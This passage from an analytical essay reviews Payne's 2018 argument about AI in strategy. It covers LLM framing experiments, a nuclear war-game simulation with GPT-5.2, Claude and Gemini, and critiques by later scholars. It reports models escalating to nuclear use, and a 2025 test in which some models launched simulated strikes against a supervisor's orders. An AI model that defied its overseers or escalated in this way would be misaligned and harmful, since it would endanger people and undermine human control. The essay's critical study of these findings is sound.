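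The mathematical test is less decisive than Payne suggests. o3's working takes it as given that value rises in a straight line with the payoff. If the prompt specified this, it ruled out any difference between gains and losses, and indifference was the correct answer. The military decisions are better evidence that the story matters, because o3 correctly worked out that the options had equal averages in about 85% of them and the framing still swayed it.

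The paper's design table also mistakenly lists 400 mathematical decisions. Two models, four scenarios, two frames and 50 repetitions make 800, and the stated total of 2,550 decisions is correct only with that number.

Payne describes these as the first tests of prospect theory on language models, but earlier studies had found such biases. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* cites work by Binz and Schulz, who found framing effects in GPT-3, a model from 2020. It also cites Horton, who found that GPT-3 reproduced the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it. This effect is very close to the article's "What we have, we hold."

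Newer work suggests the human pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested four model families in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best plan is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The models underbid by 2.67 on average, and by 3.44 when the instructions used a loss frame. According to the paper, a naive application of loss aversion would predict the opposite.

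### The nuclear crisis simulation

In the framing experiment, models made one decision at a time, with no opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and saw a description of each but not its score on the escalation scale.

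Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Their mildest action was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne described the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

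Payne uses the 95% figure for two different things. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to threats, but in the paper he also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That second count seems to include every action scored 450 or higher, and two of those actions are threats to strike cities that involve no launch, so nuclear weapons may have been used in fewer than 95% of games. A LessWrong post about the study, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

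GPT-5.2's play differed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, and its median peak on the escalation scale was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900. This again looks like prospect theory, since a losing player started to gamble, but it was also sensible play for the same reason as the coach's gamble. In one scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

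Payne also can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because he didn't run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. According to the briefing for the expected attack, success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario.

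The simulation also included random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, according to the LessWrong post. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Payne reports this clearly, but his table lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14% of its games, twice Gemini's rate.

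Most importantly, the rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the result. A human who wanted to win might also have used nuclear weapons, but Payne had no human players for comparison. He does cite Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

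### Habits from text or from the rules?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a small test which suggests that a game's rules help explain why AI players escalate. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, with no set goals and no list of moves to choose from. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

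They contrast this with the view of Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' escalation on training text that is full of coercion and deterrence theory and has much less about backing down. That explanation would mean the models have absorbed a part of human culture, whereas League and Dawson's hypothesis would put them closer to the machine Payne described in 2018, which single-mindedly pursues whatever goal it receives.

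Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's experiments, and its results suggest that the setting greatly affects how aggressively a model acts. In the 2025 framing experiment, it and the other models almost never chose the most aggressive option. In the nuclear simulation, it threatened strategic strikes in 64% of its games. Unlike the framing experiment, the simulation had an opponent, a score and a long series of turns.

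Developers' training choices also affect how much models escalate. A brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes an earlier war game in which all five models escalated to some degree. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, a method that rewards answers people approve of. Payne suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline, though he can't prove it from outside OpenAI. Such training is not a reliable safeguard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of 12 later models, in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

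The models also differ from one another in ways that seem to persist. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Payne recalls that Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when that was disastrous, and Anthropic's adapted. He sees similar tendencies in the nuclear games, which used later models. All the companies train on a great deal of human writing, so that writing alone can't explain these differences.

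### What is left of the 2018 claim

The article ends by calling AI "neither embodied nor encultured". This is at most half right about language models, which have no bodies but learn from an enormous record of human culture. Payne called AI a "cultural artefact" in 2018, but he meant that it reflected the societies that built it. He didn't expect it to learn their habits of judgement from text.

The models' readiness to use nuclear weapons may show that they lack a restraint that depends on emotion. Payne suggests that the human taboo depends partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, and that a model can write about these without feeling anything. A model could then pick up the biases people express in language without acquiring the restraint that comes from dread. This fits his 2018 warning about taking the emotion out of strategy, but a game that rewards nuclear strikes is a poor test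 of this explanation. Payne also suggests that the human taboo may look stronger than it is because no crisis between great powers has yet broken it.

The article mostly discusses game-playing systems, and nothing makes a program that only maximises a reward treat a recovered loss differently from any other gain, though even AlphaGo, the Go program Payne cites, began by imitating human experts. The claim that AI judges risk without human biases could still hold for a system that steers a drone or intercepts missiles. But the article applies it to AI in general, and language models are now the obvious candidates for the "oracle" that would advise leaders. Payne's more careful wording a page later, that an AI strategist "need not be" subject to human shortcuts, has held up better than his flat statement that it isn't.

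An AI adviser that inherits human biases may be worse for leaders than no adviser. Payne hoped that an oracle would correct poor judgement of risk. But if a president who feels cornered describes the crisis as a loss, and that description makes the model bolder, the model will confirm the president's instinct and make it look like independent analysis. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn of this kind of danger, where AI amplifies people's cognitive blind spots.

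The psychological argument for attack is therefore weak, at least for language models, though the article's points about speed and initiative don't depend on it. Nor does it follow that AI will favour defence. In Payne's border dispute, the other side already holds the land, so the bolder response is closer to a counterattack than to a defence. Two governments often claim the same territory, and each could truthfully tell its AI that it was losing something. Both systems might then take more risks. The simulation provides little evidence about who would win. The side designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but if both sides were equally likely to win each game, it would win at least 10 about 41% of the time.

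## How have later strategic-studies writers used and disputed the article?

Later writers have argued with Payne's books more than with the *Survival* article. Anthony King, a professor of defence and security studies at the University of Exeter, makes the clearest direct use of the article. In *Robot Wars*, King (2024) cites it once and Payne's books four times. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) cite Payne's 2021 book *I, Warbot* in more than a dozen notes, along with his 2018 book and his paper with Ayoub, but never the article. Other writers discuss the same claims, and their arguments are relevant to Payne's case whether or not they were responding to the article.

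King cites page 9 of the article, where Payne writes that machines able to draw conclusions from confused data "will soon be on the battlefield" and predicts that autonomous platforms will soon move faster and use force more precisely than ones that people operate. The citation is one of several in a row to writers who expect a great deal from autonomous weapons. King treats the article as a forecast about robots, which is a small part of Payne's argument.

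### Robots on the battlefield

King thinks scholars overrate drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate their own movements, and underestimate how much swarms depend on other weapons. King also thinks they are wrong to assume that autonomous weapons will favour attack.

The complaint about overrating swarms applies at least to the word "soon" on page 9. In a later book on AI and war, King describes a 2023 trial in California in which one person oversaw 97 drones as they attacked a target from several directions. The coordination was impressive, but the operators had programmed the attack in advance.

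King also objects to treating simulations as evidence about combat. In a 2020 contest, an AI beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, but it always knew exactly where its opponent was and favoured head-on shots, which human pilots aren't allowed to practise because they are too dangerous. The same objection applies to Payne's evidence on page 9, which is an earlier simulation of air combat. Payne does acknowledge a page later that unmanned aircraft can't yet fly the complex missions that pilots can, and that robots on land are clumsy on rough ground.

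The point about other weapons mostly doesn't apply to the article, since Payne expects AI and human operators to fight together and AI to have a role in logistics, intelligence and surveillance as well as in combat. He is more open to criticism where he writes that AI will "inevitably depopulate the battlefields". King (2025), in *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, disputes the same idea in Britain's defence review, which King reads as implying that autonomy will replace large numbers of troops. King argues that "true autonomy is still rare in combat" and will stay rare, and that even swarms would need programmers and operators behind the front line.

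The war in Ukraine supports the first half of that claim. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that drones there worked "in stacks rather than swarms", meaning forces layered different types of drone over the same area instead of letting the drones coordinate themselves. Kunertova, writing for King's College London, reports progress in experiments with AI-powered drones but says armed forces still need to define what autonomous systems are for.

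Some drones have nonetheless begun to pick targets. A news report, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, describes a 2024 battlefield test in which ten Ukrainian "Terminator" drones attacked Russian soldiers. It also describes Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia with an experimental targeting system. Military experts said the Russian drones flew towards a location someone had chosen, then selected the exact target themselves. The report says large swarms are probably still some way off.

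A few experimental weapons are consistent with the claim that autonomy is rare, but they make it less safe to predict that it will stay rare, because jamming gives both armies a strong reason to want more of it. Once the enemy cuts its radio link, a drone is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. Ukrainian quadcopters with AI navigation have already completed missions after Russian troops jammed their GPS. Payne described a similar pressure in 2018, although he expected it to come from speed.

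The Zaporizhzhia drones fall well short of the revolution in Payne's title. Someone decided to attack the city and where to send the drones, which only selected targets once they arrived. Although target selection can matter enormously to the people on the ground and raises the problem of control that Payne wrote about, it doesn't determine whether to fight or for what purpose.

### Does AI favour attack?

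King's notes suggest that this criticism is aimed at Payne's 2018 book, since a note citing page 179 of the book comes shortly after one citing Clausewitz's discussion of defence. But Payne makes the same prediction in the *Survival* article, so the criticism applies to it too.

King also draws on *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, who studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. An attacking aircraft has to avoid detection while looking for targets, and the defender has to find the aircraft without revealing its own radars and launchers. The same applies to drones. Air defences can shoot them down, electronic warfare can disable them, and they need support from other forces. Drones did best against opponents who were bad at hiding or finding.

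Payne's best reply is that people flew those drones, whereas his prediction was about "mature AI", which would react faster than any defence. But he concedes that defenders can have fast AI too, so the attacker's only remaining advantage would be initiative. Initiative helps most when the enemy doesn't expect the attack, and cheap drones make it much harder to assemble an attacking force unnoticed.

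In Ukraine, drones have mostly made it harder to take ground. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) say Ukraine's skill with drones is a significant reason the largest land invasion in Europe since 1945 came to a halt. UnHerd cites an estimate that drones cause 70% of casualties and describes slow, attritional fighting along stable front lines. This is probably because attacking troops have to leave cover, which lets drone cameras find them, while defenders can stay hidden for longer. Both Russia and Ukraine have drones, so both face this problem when they attack.

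This is decent evidence against Payne's prediction, but it is more about drones than AI. Drones are also not the only reason for a stalemate, since mines, artillery and a shortage of trained soldiers would slow an offensive without them.

"Attack" can also mean either taking and holding territory or striking targets far behind the front. In Ukraine, the first has become harder and the second easier. UnHerd mentions jet-powered drones that bomb cities and airbases at long range, and the Australian Army Research Centre says that cheap, precise drones have exposed weaknesses in how armies protect their rear areas. Payne doesn't separate the two meanings. His argument from Clausewitz is about the advantage of holding what one already has, so the stalemate counts against it. His warning about nuclear weapons is about strikes on missiles and submarines, and the front lines in Ukraine provide little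 evidence about those.

None of this criticism directly challenges the article's psychological thesis. If AI turned out to favour defence, one of Payne's four predictions would be wrong, but he could still argue that machines were taking over decisions from human minds. The criticism does weaken the thesis indirectly, because if autonomy on the battlefield stays rare and closely supervised, machines will be less likely to progress to decisions that matter strategically.

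### Nuclear stability

Payne warns of a successful nuclear first strike. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability*, is more worried about unintended escalation. Nuclear and conventional forces are often intermingled, so an attack on one can threaten the other. Suppose a state uses AI-guided conventional missiles to destroy a radar that directs its enemy's air defences. If the same radar also gives warning of a nuclear attack, the enemy may think one is about to begin. Johnson argues that faster warfare makes this more dangerous because it leaves less time to find out what the other side meant.

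Johnson's scenario strengthens Payne's nuclear warning because it doesn't require AI good enough to find every submarine. A modest improvement in conventional weapons might be enough to frighten someone into using nuclear weapons. But the scenario fits awkwardly with Payne's ranking of AI above the bomb. AI matters in it because nuclear weapons are so destructive, and frightened people still decide whether to use them.

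Beliefs about an enemy's AI could be dangerous in a similar way. In a 2021 podcast interview for the Carnegie Council, Payne described a RAND tabletop war game about a crisis between China and the United States and its allies. The players were all people, but they had to imagine that both sides had delegated some strategic decisions to machines. As Payne remembered it, each side assumed that the other had delegated more and would therefore escalate sooner, so each hurried to escalate first. Governments could make the same assumption and escalate even if neither had automated any decisions, though Payne said he didn't know whether a real crisis would go this way.

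Governments seem to have ruled out the most extreme version, in which AI decides to launch nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, find very little interest in this anywhere. The United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop", Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control in November 2024, and 61 states supported a similar principle at a summit in Seoul that year.

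These promises are evidence against the simple view that competition forces everyone to automate. Payne could reply that they are easy to make in peacetime and nearly impossible to verify. They also guarantee only that a person takes part, so a president with six minutes to decide and one computer-generated assessment would satisfy them.

### Who decides?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) offer the most serious challenge to the article's main thesis. In *Prediction and Judgment*, they use the economics of AI to argue that AI will make people more important in war. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgement needed to make predictions useful. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a National Interest article that appears to be their own summary, gives the example of an AI that can predict rain, while a person has to decide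 whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella.

Armies often lack the plentiful data and fairly clear aims that companies such as Amazon have, and their enemies will try to corrupt the data they do have. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty, friction and controversy instead of fast robot wars. Their earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgement in its subtitle as both "an organizational strength and a strategic liability". If a country's use of AI depends on its leaders' judgement, a rival has more reason to confuse or divide those leaders.

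Payne agrees with much of this. He wrote in 2018 that an AI's success as a strategist depends on interpreting and carrying out human wishes, and that even the best AI struggles to put information into a context that means something to people. But he doubts that the division of labour will hold. An article from CSIS, another Washington think tank, starts from a position much like Goldfarb and Lindsay's but also says the line between machine prediction and human judgement is likely to blur.

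If a system estimates an 80% chance of an attack tonight, the president still has to judge whether that is high enough to act on. If it presents the three best responses out of forty, choosing them has already involved weighing lives against territory and delay against risk, using values that someone built into the system or that it picked up in training. The president may not know what the other 37 were. Human judgement would be as important as Goldfarb and Lindsay say, but much of it would have happened earlier, somewhere else, and perhaps by accident. I think this is the best answer to them, though it is less dramatic than machines replacing strategists.

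Hunter and Bowen argue that machines can't do a commander's job at all. Machine learning relies on induction, which finds patterns in past cases and extends them to new ones. Command requires abduction, which finds the best explanation for incomplete and surprising evidence. Suppose that every time an enemy's tanks have left a town at night, a retreat has followed. Reasoning by induction, a machine would conclude that tonight's departure is another retreat. A good commander might notice that the enemy has just repaired a bridge to the north and suspect a trick. Hunter and Bowen say that the two kinds of logic aren't interchangeable, so more data and computing power won't help.

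They also complain that *I, Warbot* mentions the mathematical limits on computation, particularly undecidability, without explaining how AI would get round them. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case. Even the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can produce undecidable positions, and war is far less orderly.

Undecidability is a weak objection to AI in command. It rules out a method that always works, but human generals have never had one either, and a machine only has to do better than its opponent. This reply is harder for Payne to give because he wrote in 2018 that AIs don't readily understand the notion of "good enough".

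The argument about abduction was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Hunter and Bowen aimed it at "narrow AI" and dismissed general AI as science fiction. The language models in Payne's nuclear simulation had to work out what an opponent intended. Calling this a mere imitation of abduction disputes the name for the process rather than what the models can do. A tidy simulation can't show whether such models would cope with a real war, with its missing reports and deliberate lies.

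In his book, King directly challenges the psychological thesis. He groups Payne with Henry Kissinger and others who expect an imminent "revolution in strategic affairs", in which war becomes a contest between computers. King thinks they assume this future and then interpret the present as a step towards it. In Ukraine, President Zelensky and his generals still make the decisions, while AI sifts intelligence and helps to find targets. King sees the larger change in organisation, as technology companies now supply data and software for current operations and their employees work inside military headquarters.

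King's reading of the *Survival* article is too strong, given Payne's own doubts about AI as a strategic adviser. But King is right that there is little evidence of machines making strategy. If company engineers are gaining influence over how wars are fought, then AI is changing which people make the decisions. Payne didn't consider in 2018 that companies might work inside military headquarters.

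James Johnson, in later work, agrees with sceptics about AI's abilities that machines can't replace human commanders. But he expects people to defer to them anyway, especially in a crisis when there is too much information to absorb. Psychologists call this habit of trusting a computer's recommendations automation bias. It could make AI a strategic actor in practice even if it isn't a good strategist. This gives a reason to doubt the sceptics' usual assumption that armies won't hand decisions to a machine that makes them badly.

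Erskine and Miller apply the same concern to decisions to start a war, which they think AI could influence in two ways. An automated defence could begin the fighting, for example if underwater drones from two navies react to each other or a system retaliates against a cyberattack. An advisory system could also shape what leaders believe about a threat and their options. They call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable" because AI is already common in other fields, states fear falling behind their rivals, and technology companies now want the business. They add that attempts at international regulation have concentrated on weapons and largely ignored AI that advises leaders.

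Erskine and Miller support Payne's prediction but reject part of his reason for it. Payne thinks AI is revolutionary because it brings a new kind of mind into strategy. Erskine and Miller deny that language models deliberate, understand or exercise judgement. They worry that models imitate these abilities well enough for leaders to hand over responsibility. Payne's argument can hold even if models don't really think, provided their output reliably changes what governments do and differs from what human advisers would have said. Something other than a human mind would then be shaping strategy. The second condition is necessary because an adviser that mostly repeats what leaders already believe would change much less, and Payne's own experiments with the framing of risk suggest that models could do this.

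### What Payne said about revolutions later

By 2021 Payne was warier of the word "revolution". "There is always a revolution happening in strategic studies, isn't there?" he told the Carnegie Council, adding that people always have a book to sell or a career to make. He repeated his point that Brodie's work had remained relevant after the atomic bomb, this time to warn against expecting AI to change everything abruptly. Later in the interview, however, he still counted himself among "the revolutionaries".

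Payne kept the psychological thesis but limited where it applies. He said AI is revolutionary because non-human minds may now make decisions about killing and tactics. He found it "entirely plausible" that a machine could also run a campaign, for instance deciding when to commit the reserves. But he expected people to stay involved in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because strategy depends on questions that are difficult for machines, such as what an enemy intends and how hard it will fight. In *I, Warbot*, published the same year, he wrote that war will remain "something that is done by, and to, humans".

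At the strategic level, Payne expected people and machines to work as a team, as in centaur chess, where a human player consults a computer before choosing a move. This is close to the "oracle" of the 2018 article, but he now presented it as the likely arrangement for the next decade or so rather than as a step towards "supplanting" human judgement. This view is nearer to Goldfarb and Lindsay's than the article's boldest passages suggest.

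It also requires what he called a "firebreak" between the machines that run the campaign and the people who make the strategy, and he acknowledged that it wasn't clear where that would be. A program that commits the reserves to save a collapsing front may also widen the war before politicians have decided whether they want that.
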